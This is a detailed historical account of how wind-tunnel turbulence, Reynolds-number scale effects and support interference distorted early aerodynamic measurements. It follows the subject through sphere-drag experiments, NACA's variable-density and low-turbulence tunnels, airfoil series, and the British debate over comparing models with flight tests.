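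Tests in these tunnels could not establish how a sphere behaves in open air. In 1922 two NACA colleagues of Bacon and Reid had towed spheres on a piano wire below an aeroplane and found the fall in drag at a Reynolds number of 375,000, higher than in any tunnel. The wire may have disturbed the flow, so Bacon and Reid dropped spheres from an aeroplane at 1,000 to 3,000 feet on days with almost no wind. Observers on the ground followed each sphere through binoculars mounted on an instrument that recorded the viewing angle. They used these angles to calculate the sphere's speed, and its drag equalled its weight once it stopped accelerating.

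The spheres were hollow wax balls, large rubber beach balls and turned wooden balls. One 20-centimetre wax ball weighed 0.47 kilograms and fell at 24.8 metres per second. Another of the same size weighed 0.81 kilograms. With the same drag coefficient it would have fallen at 32.5 metres per second, but it reached 42 because its coefficient was 0.23 instead of 0.40. A third wax ball, at 1.23 kilograms, fell slightly more slowly than the second, so single drops are not very reliable. Taken together, the wax ball results put the middle of the decline in drag coefficient at a Reynolds number somewhere above 400,000. The wooden balls reached a Reynolds number of 1.5 million, and the experiments ended when the impacts had destroyed them.

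| Air | Reynolds number at the fall |
|---|---|
| Eiffel's tunnel, 16.2 cm sphere | about 130,000 |
| Eiffel's tunnel, 33 cm sphere | about 200,000 |
| Göttingen tunnel | about 300,000 |
| Free air, towed below an aeroplane (1922) | about 375,000 |
| Free air, pressure measurements (1930s) | 385,000 |

These values are not strictly comparable. The coefficient falls over a range of speeds, and before 1930 experimenters had not agreed where in that range to read the critical value, which may explain part of the gap between Eiffel's two spheres. But the order of the values is clear, and Bacon and Reid concluded that no existing tunnel came near the smoothness of the open atmosphere.

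### The airship models

Few designers needed to know the drag of a sphere, but many needed the drag of struts and airship hulls. These streamlined shapes taper gently towards the back, so the flow stays attached almost to the end and leaves little wake. Friction causes much of their drag, so a turbulent boundary layer, which lowers the drag of a sphere, raises the drag of an airship.

In 1923 Britain's National Physical Laboratory began sending two airship models to many of the world's wind tunnels. Every laboratory tested the same two models, so differences in how models were made could not explain any disagreement in the results. According to Dryden, the results from tunnels in the United States differed from their mean by as much as 50 per cent.

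The tunnels also gave different results for how drag changes with size. In turbulent air, the models' drag coefficient was high and fell as the Reynolds number rose, while in smooth air it was much lower and usually rose at the higher Reynolds numbers. The fall in turbulent air makes sense if the boundary layer was already turbulent over most of the hull, since the friction coefficient of a turbulent layer slowly declines as the Reynolds number rises. In smooth air, a higher Reynolds number moves the start of turbulence forward along the hull, so more of the surface has high friction.

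A designer has to extend one of these curves to full size, at a Reynolds number far beyond the last measurement. Dryden warned that two engineers can reach the same figure for the full-size airship from very different measurements of the model. An engineer with a turbulent tunnel extends a falling curve to a value well below anything measured, while an engineer with a smooth tunnel sees little change and uses the low measured value as it stands. Dryden therefore rejected the claim, made for several tunnels, that their turbulence must match the atmosphere's because their extrapolated results had agreed with full-scale values in a few cases. The turbulence of the atmosphere also varies from hour to hour, so no single tunnel could match it.

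### Measuring the turbulence itself

Until then, experimenters had mostly inferred turbulence from the sphere drag it was supposed to explain, so they needed a direct measurement to avoid circular reasoning. Kuethe and Dryden (1931), in *Effect of Turbulence in Wind-Tunnel Measurements*, measured the fluctuations in air speed at the US National Bureau of Standards with a hot-wire anemometer, a very fine wire heated by an electric current. Faster air cools the wire and changes its electrical resistance, so the voltage across it changes with the air speed. Even a fine wire takes time to heat and cool, so an electrical circuit has to correct for the delay.

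They expressed turbulence as the average fluctuation in speed divided by the mean speed. They found that the drag of both spheres and airship models varied with this number, and they drew a curve that let other laboratories find a tunnel's turbulence by testing a sphere in it. To make such tests comparable, they defined the critical Reynolds number as the one at which the sphere's drag coefficient is 0.3.

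Dryden then spent 18 months trying to smooth the airflow in one of the Bureau's tunnels. Much of the turbulence came from the honeycomb, the grid of tubes that straightened the flow, because each tube shed eddies. Changing the tubes' size and wall thickness had little effect. Removing the honeycomb gave the smoothest air most of the time, but large disturbances kept sweeping through, and the sphere jerked from one position to another. Placing the honeycomb far upstream, in a wide entrance where the air moved slowly, worked much better because the eddies had time to die away before they reached the model.

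As measurements accumulated, the curve linking turbulence to the sphere's critical Reynolds number fitted them less and less well. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology noticed that larger spheres had slightly lower critical values in the same air. Dryden and colleagues therefore studied eddy size. They put five square-mesh screens in the tunnel one at a time, with openings from a quarter of an inch to five inches, and took two kinds of measurements behind each.

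The intensity of the turbulence is √(mean of u²) / U, where u is the fluctuation in speed and U the mean speed. To find its scale, they placed two hot wires a distance y apart across the stream and calculated the correlation between the fluctuations u₁ and u₂ at the two wires:

R(y) = mean(u₁u₂) / [√(mean of u₁²) × √(mean of u₂²)]

R is 1 when the wires are so close together that the same eddy covers both, and it drops towards 0 as they move apart. The area under the curve of R against y is a length, L, which roughly measures the size of the eddies.

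They then tested spheres of 5 and 8.55 inches behind the screens. Neither intensity nor scale alone could account for the critical Reynolds numbers. But the British physicist Geoffrey Ingram Taylor (not the American ship designer who gave the 1925 lecture) had suggested combining them as

intensity × (D / L)^(1/5)

where D is the sphere's diameter. Apart from a few readings taken too close to a screen, the results for both spheres and all five screens then fell on a single curve. D/L and the intensity are both pure numbers, and they are the ratios that the original list had lacked. Because of the fifth root, scale has much less influence than intensity: a sphere twice as large behaves as if the turbulence were only 15 per cent stronger.

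The distance from the screen mattered too. Behind the five-inch mesh, the critical Reynolds number was about 108,000 at 6.4 feet and about 146,000 at 11.2 feet. Two laboratories with identical tunnels would therefore measure different critical Reynolds numbers for the same sphere if one of them hung it five feet further downstream.

### The turbulence factor

Engineers wanted a simple correction, and the sphere provided one. Robert Platt of NACA had measured the pressures on spheres in flight and on a moving carriage, and these gave a critical Reynolds number of 385,000 in air without turbulence. NCSU's *Wind Tunnel Turbulence Study* (2018), a laboratory exercise for engineering students, gives the usual definition:

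turbulence factor = 385,000 / critical Reynolds number of a sphere in the tunnel

The turbulence factor is based on the idea that turbulence makes the flow in the tunnel resemble the flow in free air at a higher Reynolds number. Multiplying the test's Reynolds number by this factor gives the higher value, called the effective Reynolds number.

Dryden and colleagues tested three five-inch bowling balls in a three-foot tunnel and obtained critical Reynolds numbers of 273,000, 276,000 and 272,000. The first value gives a turbulence factor of 385,000 / 273,000 = 1.41. A model wing tested in this tunnel at a Reynolds number of 1,000,000 therefore has an effective Reynolds number of about 1,410,000, and engineers should compare the result with flight at that value. Eiffel's tunnel, with a critical value of 130,000, would have had a factor of about 3.

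The correction treats turbulence as if it only shifted the whole curve of drag or lift along the Reynolds number axis. Dryden and colleagues warned that this is an approximation. The pressure changes differently along a wing than around a sphere, so the same turbulence moves the critical point by a different amount, and a factor measured on a sphere may not suit a wing. Two different wings may also need different factors. The factor depends somewhat on the size of the sphere too, so it is not strictly a property of the tunnel. Dryden and colleagues still thought the correction good enough for engineering practice, because the size of the eddies had so little effect compared with the intensity of the turbulence. By their figures, differences in turbulence could change the drag of a sphere by a factor of 4, the drag of an airship model by a factor of 2 and the maximum lift of a wing by a factor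 of 1.3.

### Whether a tunnel should be smooth

If turbulence imitates a higher Reynolds number, one might deliberately make a tunnel turbulent. Full-size aircraft have a turbulent boundary layer over most of their surface, whereas a small model in smooth air has a laminar one. Dryden took this argument seriously but thought it oversimplified the flow. Turbulent boundary layers differ in thickness, in friction and in how the speed varies across them. A layer that a screen has made turbulent on a small model is not a miniature of the layer on an aircraft.

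Wieselsberger had already given practical reasons to prefer smooth air. Laboratories also tested full-size parts such as radiators and landing gear, for which added turbulence would introduce error, and they needed a steady stream to calibrate instruments. An experimenter can add turbulence to a smooth tunnel within minutes by putting in a screen, but removing turbulence is much harder.

By the 1930s, the effect of tunnel turbulence on results had damaged trust in model tests. Eckert (2017), in *A Kind of Boundary-Layer 'Flutter'*, describes how the same models at the same Reynolds number gave different results in different tunnels, even within NACA's own laboratory at Langley, where the pressurised tunnel had its own turbulence. Some engineers reassured themselves that the boundary layer in flight would be turbulent anyway, but turbulence in flight proved different from turbulence in a tunnel.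 Designers also began to look for wings that kept their boundary layer laminar for as long as possible, which they could not test in a turbulent tunnel. In 1937 NACA approved a new low-turbulence tunnel at Langley, officially to study ice on aircraft, because boundary-layer research sounded too academic to justify the cost.

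## The variable-density tunnel of 1923 and its own errors

The dispute over spheres concerned Reynolds numbers that an ordinary tunnel could reach. For models of complete aeroplanes, the Reynolds numbers in tunnels around 1920 were at most a tenth of those in flight, however smooth the air. In 1921 Munk, at NACA in Washington, and Margoulis, in its Paris office, each proposed closing the gap by changing the gas in the tunnel. NACA built Munk's version. It reached the Reynolds numbers of flight almost at once, but NACA's engineers took more than a decade to identify the other errors in its results.

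### Two proposals for a sealed tunnel

Margoulis wanted to fill a closed tunnel with carbon dioxide, compress it to about 15 atmospheres and cool it to −20°C. In his example, a 300-horsepower fan moved the gas at 30 metres per second through a tunnel two metres across. He calculated a Reynolds number of 81 million, based on wingspan, which matches that of a transport aeroplane with a 25-metre span flying at 43 metres per second. An ordinary tunnel three metres across would have needed about 217,000 horsepower to reach the same Reynolds number. Margoulis gave this figure only to show that nobody could build such a tunnel, because its air would have to move far faster than sound.

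For a tunnel of given size and Reynolds number, his scheme cut the power needed by a factor of 1,088. In his formula the power falls with the square of the pressure, so 15 atmospheres gives a factor of 225. Carbon dioxide contributes a further factor of about 4, and cooling less than 1.2. These figures suggest that compressed air alone would achieve most of the saving.

Margoulis's scheme did have one advantage unrelated to viscosity. At a tenth of an atmosphere, the same fan could drive the gas much faster and match the Mach number of a full-size propeller. In an ordinary tunnel the Reynolds number and the Mach number rise together with the speed, but in his tunnel an experimenter could have varied them separately.

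Munk proposed using ordinary air at high pressure. This works because compression raises the density of air but hardly changes its viscosity. Friction in a gas comes from molecules carrying momentum between faster and slower layers. At twice the density, there are twice as many molecules to carry it, but each travels only half as far before hitting another, so it comes from a layer whose speed differs only half as much, and the friction stays the same. The rule fails when a gas is so compressed that it no longer behaves like an ideal gas, and Munk pointed out that carbon dioxide reaches that state much sooner than air, especially when cold.

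Dense air loads the model far less than fast air does, but Munk still worried about the load, because a heavily loaded model needs thick supports, which disturb the flow. He advised designers to choose the highest dynamic pressure the supports could withstand without causing too much error, and to design the rest of the tunnel around it.

He thought compressed air could work even for airships. For a ship 655 feet long flying at 95 miles an hour, he sketched a tunnel only two feet across, using air at 100 atmospheres and a one-hundredth-scale model. It would have needed about 1,000 horsepower.

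The design work went less smoothly. In October 1921 F. H. Norton, the chief physicist at Langley, complained to headquarters that three draughtsmen were spending almost all their time on it with very little result. He wrote that Munk seemed to have no clear idea of what he wanted, except that he didn't want anything Norton or his colleague Griffith suggested. Norton asked for the work to move to Washington.

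### The tank at Langley

*The N.A.C.A. Variable-Density Wind Tunnel*, by NACA engineers Jacobs and Abbott, dates the end of construction to March 1923, though some histories date the tunnel to 1922. The first tunnel was wooden and stood inside a steel tank. It burned in August 1927, but the tank survived without serious damage. NACA rebuilt the inside with fireproof materials and an open test section, but this version shook and its air speed was unsteady, so NACA rebuilt it again. The tunnel that produced the best-known results dates from December 1930.

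The tank could hold air at 21 atmospheres. Its builders riveted it together from overlapping plates of heavy steel, like a steam boiler, and it weighed about 100 tons with its contents. The air flowed through a central passage with a test section five feet across, the same width as Langley's first tunnel, and returned through a ring-shaped passage around it. Two compressors took about 70 minutes to fill the tank to 20 atmospheres. Nobody could reach the model while the tank was under pressure, so the staff worked the balance with electric motors and read it through small glass windows.

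Two observers and a recorder ran each test. One observer held the air speed steady, balanced the drag, and switched on signal lamps when the speed was right. The other balanced the lift and the pitching moment. The recorder calculated and plotted the coefficients during the test, with the speed chosen so that the counters on the balance gave them almost directly. Most of the models were wings of duralumin, an aluminium alloy, with a chord of 5 inches and a span of 30 inches. A machine cut them using an enlarged template, and the staff finished them by hand and polished them.

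### The Sperry Messenger test

The US Army asked NACA to test a model of a complete aeroplane in the tunnel, the Sperry Messenger biplane used in the earlier drag coefficient example. Munk and Diehl ran the one-tenth scale model, without a propeller, at five pressures from 1 to about 20 atmospheres. They kept the air speed between about 21 and 23 metres per second, so almost all of the change in Reynolds number came from density. The Reynolds number rose from 189,000 to 3.4 million, which the real aircraft would reach at about 92 miles an hour. The forces also rose, and in the densest air, with its nose up at 18 degrees, the two-foot-wide model produced about 109 kilograms of lift.

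The lift coefficient hardly changed with the Reynolds number except near its maximum, where it was about 4 per cent higher at the top of the range. Drag changed far more. With the model at zero degrees to the stream, the drag coefficient fell from 0.0701 to 0.0423.

The model was simplified in the usual way, with many small parts left off. Munk and Diehl therefore had 31 changes made to bring it closer to the real aircraft and tested it again at three pressures. The changes included a new engine with cooling fins and valve gear, a hollowed-out cockpit, control cables, an oil filler cap and a drain cock for the fuel tank. The model-makers also twisted the ends of the bracing wires to imitate turnbuckles.

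| Drag coefficient at 0° | 1 atmosphere | About 20 atmospheres | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0701 | 0.0423 | 40% |
| Model with 31 changes | 0.0725 | 0.0539 | 26% |
| Increase due to the changes | 3% | 27% | |

The small parts added more than a quarter to the drag at the Reynolds number of flight, but an engineer with an ordinary tunnel would have concluded that they made almost no difference. The pattern was the same at other angles. At 6 degrees the changes added 1 per cent to the drag in thin air and 14 per cent in dense air, and at 12 degrees they added less than 1 per cent in thin air and 9 per cent in dense air.

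The 3 per cent figure needs a small qualification. Munk and Diehl give a Reynolds number of 189,000 for the first run and 165,000 for the matching run with the detailed model, but the air speed implied by their dynamic pressure gives only about 172,000 for the first run. The two Reynolds numbers were therefore probably closer than the printed values suggest.

The results also show how two errors can hide each other. If the detailed model in dense air gave the true drag, the original model in ordinary air would overestimate it by 30 per cent. Adding the details in ordinary air would raise the overestimate to 35 per cent, because leaving off the fittings had partly compensated for the low Reynolds number. Testing the original model in dense air would give a drag 22 per cent too low. An engineer who corrected only one error could not tell from the result whether the other remained.

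Munk and Diehl could not fully explain why the details mattered so much more in dense air. They suggested that the drag coefficient of some added parts might rise with the Reynolds number once those parts interfered with the flow around their neighbours. They also thought much of the scale effect might come from the model's struts and wires, and recommended further tests with the main changes made one at a time.

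For each angle, the drag coefficient followed a simple rule:

C_D ∝ Reⁿ

At zero degrees, the exponent n was about −0.15 for the original model and about −0.09 for the detailed model. A tenfold increase in Reynolds number therefore cut the drag coefficient by about 29 per cent for the original model and 19 per cent for the detailed one. Because n depended on the angle and on how many fittings the model had, engineers could not use the rule to correct ordinary tunnel tests of a different aeroplane without further tests.

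The test is strong evidence that both the Reynolds number and the small parts affect drag, but much weaker evidence that the tunnel gave the real aeroplane's drag. In their summary, Munk and Diehl claimed that data from an accurate model at the full Reynolds number "agree very closely with free-flight data", but they were more cautious in their discussion. They wrote there that flight research had not gone far enough for a complete comparison, though they judged from the available flight data that the detailed model was substantially correct and better than the original. They printed no flight measurements next to their own.

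### Wing sections by number

A wing section, the shape of a wing cut from front to back, is easier to copy than a whole aeroplane because it has no cables or drain cocks. It was also what designers most wanted to know about. The sections in common use came from tests at low Reynolds numbers, many of them in Göttingen, and nobody could be sure that the best shape on a small model would also be the best on an aircraft.

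Munk and Miller's *Model Tests with a Systematic Series of 27 Wing Sections* reported the tunnel's first attempt to answer this with a family of related shapes. They began with three symmetrical sections of different thickness and curved the centre lines by various amounts. On all of these shapes, the point where the lift acts should stay nearly fixed as the wing's angle changes, which makes an aircraft easier to balance. The models were about one-tenth of full size and the air moved at about half of flying speed, so a pressure of 20 atmospheres brought the Reynolds number up to that of flight.

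The best sections had a thickness of 8 to 12 per cent of the chord and only slight curvature. Their lowest drag was much smaller than engineers were used to seeing in ordinary tunnels, but their greatest lift was not always larger. Munk and Miller were also checking the new tunnel against others. When the staff ran it at one atmosphere, a given section behaved much as it did in other tunnels, so the low drag was probably due to the dense air rather than a peculiarity of the tunnel. The dense-air figures could still be wrong for flight, because this check would not reveal any error that the new tunnel shared with the old ones.

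The larger programme ran from April 1931 to February 1932. Jacobs, Ward and Pinkerton (1935), in *The Characteristics of 78 Related Airfoil Sections*, started from the observation that two successful sections, the Göttingen 398 and the American Clark Y, are nearly the same shape once their centre lines are straightened and their thicknesses made equal. They described this common shape with an equation. If x is the distance from the front edge and t the greatest thickness, both as fractions of the chord, the surface lies above and below the centre line by

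y = (t / 0.20) × (0.2969√x − 0.126x − 0.3516x² + 0.2843x³ − 0.1015x⁴)

The centre line consists of two parabolas that meet at its highest point. If that point has height m and lies at a distance p from the front, the centre line is

y = (m / p²)(2px − x²) in front of it, and

y = [m / (1 − p)²] × [(1 − 2p) + 2px − x²] behind it.

Three numbers therefore define the whole wing section, and NACA wrote them as four digits. In the NACA 2412, the centre line rises by 2 per cent of the chord, its highest point is 40 per cent of the way back, and the wing's maximum thickness is 12 per cent of the chord. At the centre line's highest point, the thickness equation puts each surface 5.8 per cent of the chord from the centre line. On a wing with a 1.5-metre chord, the upper surface there is 11.7 centimetres above the straight line from front to back edge, and the lower surface is 5.7 centimetres below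 it.

Seven thicknesses, and four heights and six positions of the centre line's highest point, give 133 different sections, because a symmetrical section has no highest point to move. Jacobs and colleagues tested 68 of them at a Reynolds number of about 3 million, along with ten others. They first varied the thickness with the same centre line, and then varied the centre line at a thickness of 12 per cent.

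The charts let designers compare wing sections as a set of trade-offs rather than as unrelated shapes. A thick wing has room for deep spars, so it can be lighter for the same strength, but it has more drag. The charts showed how much drag each extra per cent of thickness added. Designers could also use them to estimate the performance of untested sections, as long as the properties changed smoothly across the family.

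This made comparisons between sections more important than the exact drag of any one section. An error that added the same amount to every reading would hardly have affected a designer's choice. Munk had expected errors of this kind, regular enough not to spoil comparisons between tests.

### Turbulence in the dense air

The air in the tunnel was very turbulent. *The Langley Two-Dimensional Low-Turbulence Pressure Tunnel* (von Doenhoff and Abbott, 1947) gives the critical Reynolds number of a sphere in it as 150,000, not much higher than in Eiffel's tunnel. (This is Frank Abbott, not the Ira Abbott who described the older tunnel.) The critical value in free air is 385,000, so the tunnel had a turbulence factor of about 2.6. A wing tested at a Reynolds number of 3.2 million therefore had an effective value of about 8.2 million. If the air was equally turbulent before the fire, the Sperry Messenger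 model had an effective Reynolds number of nearly 9 million, well above any the real aircraft could reach.

NACA's engineers knew about the turbulence but for some time thought it harmless or even helpful, because the fairly rough wings of the day had mostly turbulent boundary layers in flight anyway.

Drag, however, needs a second correction besides multiplying the Reynolds number by 2.6. A higher Reynolds number moves the start of the turbulent layer forward and lowers the friction coefficient within that layer, whereas stream turbulence only moves the start forward. NACA's Report 586, published in 1937, therefore assigned the measurements to the higher Reynolds number and also subtracted 0.0011 from the drag coefficient. The standard formula for a flat plate with turbulent layers on both sides gives the same drop in drag coefficient between Reynolds numbers of 3.2 and 8.2 million. A further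 correction removed the extra drag of the wing's tips, since designers wanted the drag of the section alone.

These adjustments matter because a good thin section had a drag coefficient of only about 0.007, and 0.0011 is roughly a sixth of that.

### How the struts penalised thick wings

Even the corrected drag coefficients were too large. Jacobs and Abbott (1939) explained in *Airfoil Section Data Obtained in the N.A.C.A. Variable-Density Tunnel* that results from foreign tunnels and from Langley's full-scale tunnel, which was big enough for whole aeroplanes, repeatedly came out lower. The gap widened as the wings became thicker, so the error biased the ranking of the sections against thick wings.

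Turbulence seemed the obvious cause of the disagreement between the variable-density tunnel and the smoother full-scale tunnel, so NACA tested it directly. Engineers attached strings to the surface of a NACA 0012 wing in both tunnels to make the boundary layer become turbulent at the same place in each. If the tunnels had disagreed because turbulence moved this point by the wrong amount, their results should now have matched about as well as the Reynolds number correction allowed, but they still differed by too much.

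A clue came from the full-scale tunnel, where the engineers had measured drag both from the force on the wing and from the loss of momentum in the air behind it. The results differed, and by more on thick wings than on thin ones. When the engineers added dummy struts, the change in drag confirmed their suspicion that the supports were altering the flow around the wing.

In the variable-density tunnel, struts held the wing from below. The staff found the struts' drag by mounting a hollow dummy wing separately from the balance, with the struts inside it, and measuring the force on the struts alone. This measurement included the wing's effect on the struts, but according to the tunnel's own description, the staff usually neglected the struts' effect on the wing.

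For the 1939 report, Jacobs and Abbott measured it by mounting each wing in three ways:

- on the usual struts
- on the usual struts together with a second set of supports, mostly thin wires at the wing tips
- on the second set alone

The difference between the first two readings gave the drag of the second set of struts. Subtracting this from the third reading gave the drag of the wing without the struts, which the experimenters compared with the usual result. An earlier attempt, described in Report 586, had used the same method on two wings and found nothing definite. This time the tunnel had a better balance and the series included much thicker wings, with thicknesses up to 40 per cent of the chord.

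The interference was easy to measure. For the five symmetrical sections, it followed a smooth curve that rose with thickness from zero for an infinitely thin wing. Jacobs and Abbott thought it acted largely like buoyancy. If air pressure falls from the front of a body to the back, the difference pushes the body backwards, and the push is greater on a thick body than on a thin one.

| Lowest drag coefficient | NACA 0018 | NACA 0025 | Difference |
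|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 0.0108 | 0.0143 | 0.0035 |
| After the corrections for turbulence and wing tips | 0.0088 | 0.0119 | 0.0031 |
| After the 1939 corrections | 0.0071 | 0.0092 | 0.0021 |

Part of the fall in each column comes from the higher Reynolds number of the later figures, not from the removal of errors. The differences between the two sections are a better guide to the error. Increasing the wing's thickness from 18 to 25 per cent had appeared to add 0.0035 to the drag coefficient, but the corrected increase was only 0.0021. The first round of corrections had removed little of this bias because it dealt mainly with errors that affected all sections in much the same way.

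To choose a section, designers often divided its greatest lift coefficient by its lowest drag coefficient, which indicates how wide a range of speeds a wing can cover. The correction changed the best thickness only slightly for plain wings, but for a popular family of sections with flaps it raised the best thickness from 11 per cent of the chord to 12.5 or 13. The penalty for exceeding the best thickness was also smaller than the old charts implied, so a designer who wanted a strong, light wing could make it thicker still. The error had probably not ruined any aircraft, but it had pushed designers towards thinner wings than they needed, through the comparisons that NACA had considered safe.

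After correction, results from the variable-density and full-scale tunnels agreed well for three symmetrical sections from 9 to 18 per cent thick. Agreement with Britain's compressed-air tunnel was good for the NACA 0025 but poor for the 0012, whose drag stopped falling at the higher Reynolds numbers in the British results but kept falling in NACA's. The disagreement mattered because large aeroplanes flew at Reynolds numbers beyond the range of either tunnel, so designers had to extrapolate. Jacobs and Abbott admitted that it cast doubt on NACA's extrapolation formula, but had no better one. They recommended the corrected figures for immediate use, but wrote that recent data suggested no correction would ultimately make the tunnel's results satisfactory.

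### The low-turbulence pressure tunnel

By then NACA was working on a replacement. According to von Doenhoff and Abbott, the effective Reynolds number had worked reasonably well for the maximum lift of some wing sections but not for drag. No correction could help with the new wings designed to keep their boundary layer laminar, because the tunnel's turbulence destroyed the laminar flow that the engineers wanted to measure.

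NACA first built a full-size trial version that ran at ordinary pressure. It was approved in 1937 as an icing tunnel and opened in April 1938. Its test section was 3 feet wide and 7½ feet high. The model wing reached from one wall to the other, so it had no tips and needed no struts in the air stream. This removed the cause of the support error, whose size the 1939 report could only estimate.

To smooth the air, the designers passed it slowly through a chamber 21 feet square and then squeezed it into a test section with about one-twentieth of the area. Squeezing the stream raises its average speed much more than it raises the fluctuations, so the fluctuations become smaller in proportion. In the variable-density tunnel, the return passage had only about three times the area of the test section.

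The first wing section tested there, in June 1938, was designed for low drag. Its drag coefficient was 0.0030, about half the lowest value previously measured on a section of similar thickness. A comparison with the known friction of laminar and turbulent layers indicated that the flow was laminar over more than half of the surface.

Even this air was not as smooth as the atmosphere. The boundary layer on some wings stayed laminar noticeably longer in flight than on the models. Hot-wire measurements in January 1940 also showed stronger turbulence directly downstream of the joints in the wide chamber's honeycomb. The engineers had already begun looking for better screens in late 1939, using a smaller tunnel where they could watch smoke pass through the mesh. A screen breaks up large eddies, but above a certain speed its own wires shed small ones. The air in the wide chamber stayed below that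 speed when the wires were only 0.0065 inches thick.

The staff hung seven such screens one behind the other, three inches apart, so that eddies from one could die away before the next. They sewed the strips of mesh together with a single fine wire to avoid a seam that would disturb the air. In January 1941 the turbulence was 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of the air speed, about a tenth of its earlier level and close to the smallest amount the instrument could detect. The drag on one low-drag section now began to rise at a markedly higher Reynolds number than before, although the model was the same.

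The pressure tunnel combined this smooth stream with Munk's compressed air. Its steel shell was 146 feet long and could hold air at up to 10 atmospheres, half the pressure of the older tunnel. The new tunnel needed less pressure because a model that spans the tunnel can have a much longer chord. At the same air speed, a two-foot chord at 10 atmospheres gives 2.4 times the Reynolds number of a five-inch chord at 20.

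The new tunnel, however, could test only wing sections. An earlier NACA study had found that engineers could calculate the behaviour of an ordinary tapered wing well enough from that of its sections. Measuring the drag of an engine, a cockpit or bracing wires, which had made such a difference to the Sperry Messenger, still required tests of a complete aeroplane.

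## Tunnel results compared with full-size flight

Flight is in principle the final test of any prediction from a model, because the aeroplane has the right size, speed and air. For many years, though, engineers could measure the forces on a wooden wing in a tunnel more precisely than those on an aeroplane in flight, so when a prediction and a flight test disagreed, either could be wrong.

### Measuring drag in flight

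In steady level flight, an aeroplane's lift equals its weight, which the ground crew can measure on a scale. Its drag equals the thrust of its propeller, which is much harder to find. Early researchers estimated the thrust from the engine's power P and the propeller's efficiency η, the share of the power that pushes the aircraft forward:

drag = thrust = ηP / V

Dividing by the dynamic pressure and the wing area gives

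C_D = 2ηP / (ρSV³)

Every quantity on the right-hand side of the equation introduces its own error. If the researcher assumes a propeller efficiency of 75 per cent when the true value is 70, the drag coefficient comes out 7 per cent too high. If the airspeed indicator reads 2 per cent low, this adds another 6 per cent because the speed is cubed. The researcher calculates the density ρ from the day's air pressure and temperature, and a thermometer error of 3°C changes it by 1 per cent.

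A pilot can avoid having to know the thrust by closing the throttle and gliding. The ratio of drag to lift then equals the rate of descent divided by the forward speed. But the idle propeller adds drag of its own, and the air is rarely still. An aeroplane gliding at 35 metres per second with drag one-eighth of its lift sinks at about 4.4 metres per second. If the air is rising at 0.3 metres per second, too gently for the pilot to notice, the drag will seem 7 per cent lower than it is.

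Propeller efficiency was a particular weakness in flight measurements of drag. Taylor thought full-scale propeller tests in free flight were so difficult that engineers had to learn how propellers behave mainly from models. A flight measurement of drag could therefore depend on a model test of the propeller, so it was not fully independent of the method it was supposed to check.

### The British dispute over scale effect

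British researchers argued over these uncertainties during the First World War. Riddle (2021) recounts in *Winds of change* that the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics oversaw research at two main sites. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) at Teddington had run a wind tunnel since 1903. The Royal Aircraft Factory at Farnborough, later the Royal Aircraft Establishment, had tunnels too, but its staff also tested aeroplanes in the air. NPL researchers trusted their models, while those at Farnborough put more weight on flight measurements. By the spring of 1917 the Committee had a subcommittee on scale effect.

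Leonard Bairstow, who led the NPL's work on aeroplanes, gave the subcommittee a list of five possible reasons for a disagreement between model and flight:

- errors in the model tests
- models that did not cover the actual shapes and combinations of shapes on the aeroplane
- errors in applying the model results to full size
- errors in the full-scale tests
- scale effect itself

His list was a good defence of the NPL's models, because a gap between prediction and flight does not prove that a model's coefficients change with size. Any of the other four causes could produce it. Bairstow cited a recent report by Henry Tizard on how engines lose power at altitude when the mixture of petrol and air changes. If the engine delivered less power than the researchers assumed, they would overestimate the drag.

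The subcommittee arranged engine tests. William Farren of the Royal Aircraft Factory replied in May that changes in the mixture had little effect on an aeroplane's speed. Even so, they could cause a larger error in the calculated drag. Because the power needed grows with roughly the cube of the speed, a 6 per cent loss of power slows an aeroplane by only about 2 per cent, but someone who calculates the drag coefficient without knowing about the loss will make it 6 per cent too high.

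Farnborough argued that designers needed to know how fast an aeroplane would go with its real engine, wires and fittings, and that flight tests included all of these without anyone having to list them. In November 1917 the subcommittee considered a collection of Farnborough data for predicting performance, much of which had been circulating among aircraft firms since February. Rules based on flight data could work well for an aeroplane similar to earlier ones even if nobody could tell how much of the correction was due to scale effect and how much to engine or propeller errors, but that uncertainty mattered for an unusual aeroplane.

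Doubts about the NPL's methods continued after the war. Cowley's *Wind Tunnel Work at the N.P.L* described the laboratory's equipment and tests to an audience of engineers. One self-confessed critic said he was glad the NPL was coming to realise that its experiments were less useful to designers than people had thought. He wanted the laboratory to concentrate on theory and leave designers to run their own tests.

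During the 1920s, researchers on both sides investigated several of the causes on Bairstow's list. The NPL organised international trials in which laboratories tested the same wing section, the R.A.F. 15, to look for errors in the model tests. Prandtl's circulation theory, which explains lift by the way air circulates around a wing, helped engineers apply the results. They could use it to calculate how drag depends on a wing's aspect ratio (its span divided by its chord) and how tunnel walls alter the flow. Both effects could otherwise be mistaken for scale effect.

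According to David Bloor's 2011 history, *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, the NPL team accepted this German theory reluctantly and after many years, largely because of Hermann Glauert. Meanwhile, researchers at Farnborough measured the lift and drag of a Bristol Fighter biplane with wings of three aspect ratios and reported the results in 1923. A committee report on scale effect in complete aeroplanes followed in March 1924.

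No single experiment seems to have settled the dispute. Bairstow was right that scale effect was only one of several possible causes, but low-Reynolds-number models could not show how large it was. Britain eventually adopted a remedy like Munk's, the NPL's compressed-air tunnel, which came into use in 1933, according to Riddle. McKinnon Wood (1932), who had worked on aerodynamics at Farnborough, told fellow engineers that they needed both model and full-scale research to support their "somewhat sketchy frame of theory".

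### An aeroplane inside the tunnel

NACA instead put the whole aeroplane in a tunnel, where engineers could measure its drag directly with a balance, in a steady air stream and without knowing its thrust. The Full-Scale Tunnel at Langley opened in 1931 and cost just under $900,000. It occupied a nine-storey building, Riddle notes, and was then the largest wind tunnel in the world. Its air stream was 30 feet high and 60 feet wide, enough for a complete aeroplane with a wingspan of about 40 feet. The first aeroplane in the tunnel was a Vought O3U-1 observation biplane.

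The tunnel's airstream reached only 118 miles an hour. That was close to the flying speed of many aeroplanes in 1931, but a Second World War fighter could fly three times as fast. Even though the actual fighter was tested, its Reynolds number in the tunnel was only a third of its value in flight through air of the same density. Its Mach number was also a third of the flight value, so the tests could not reveal problems that appeared near the speed of sound.

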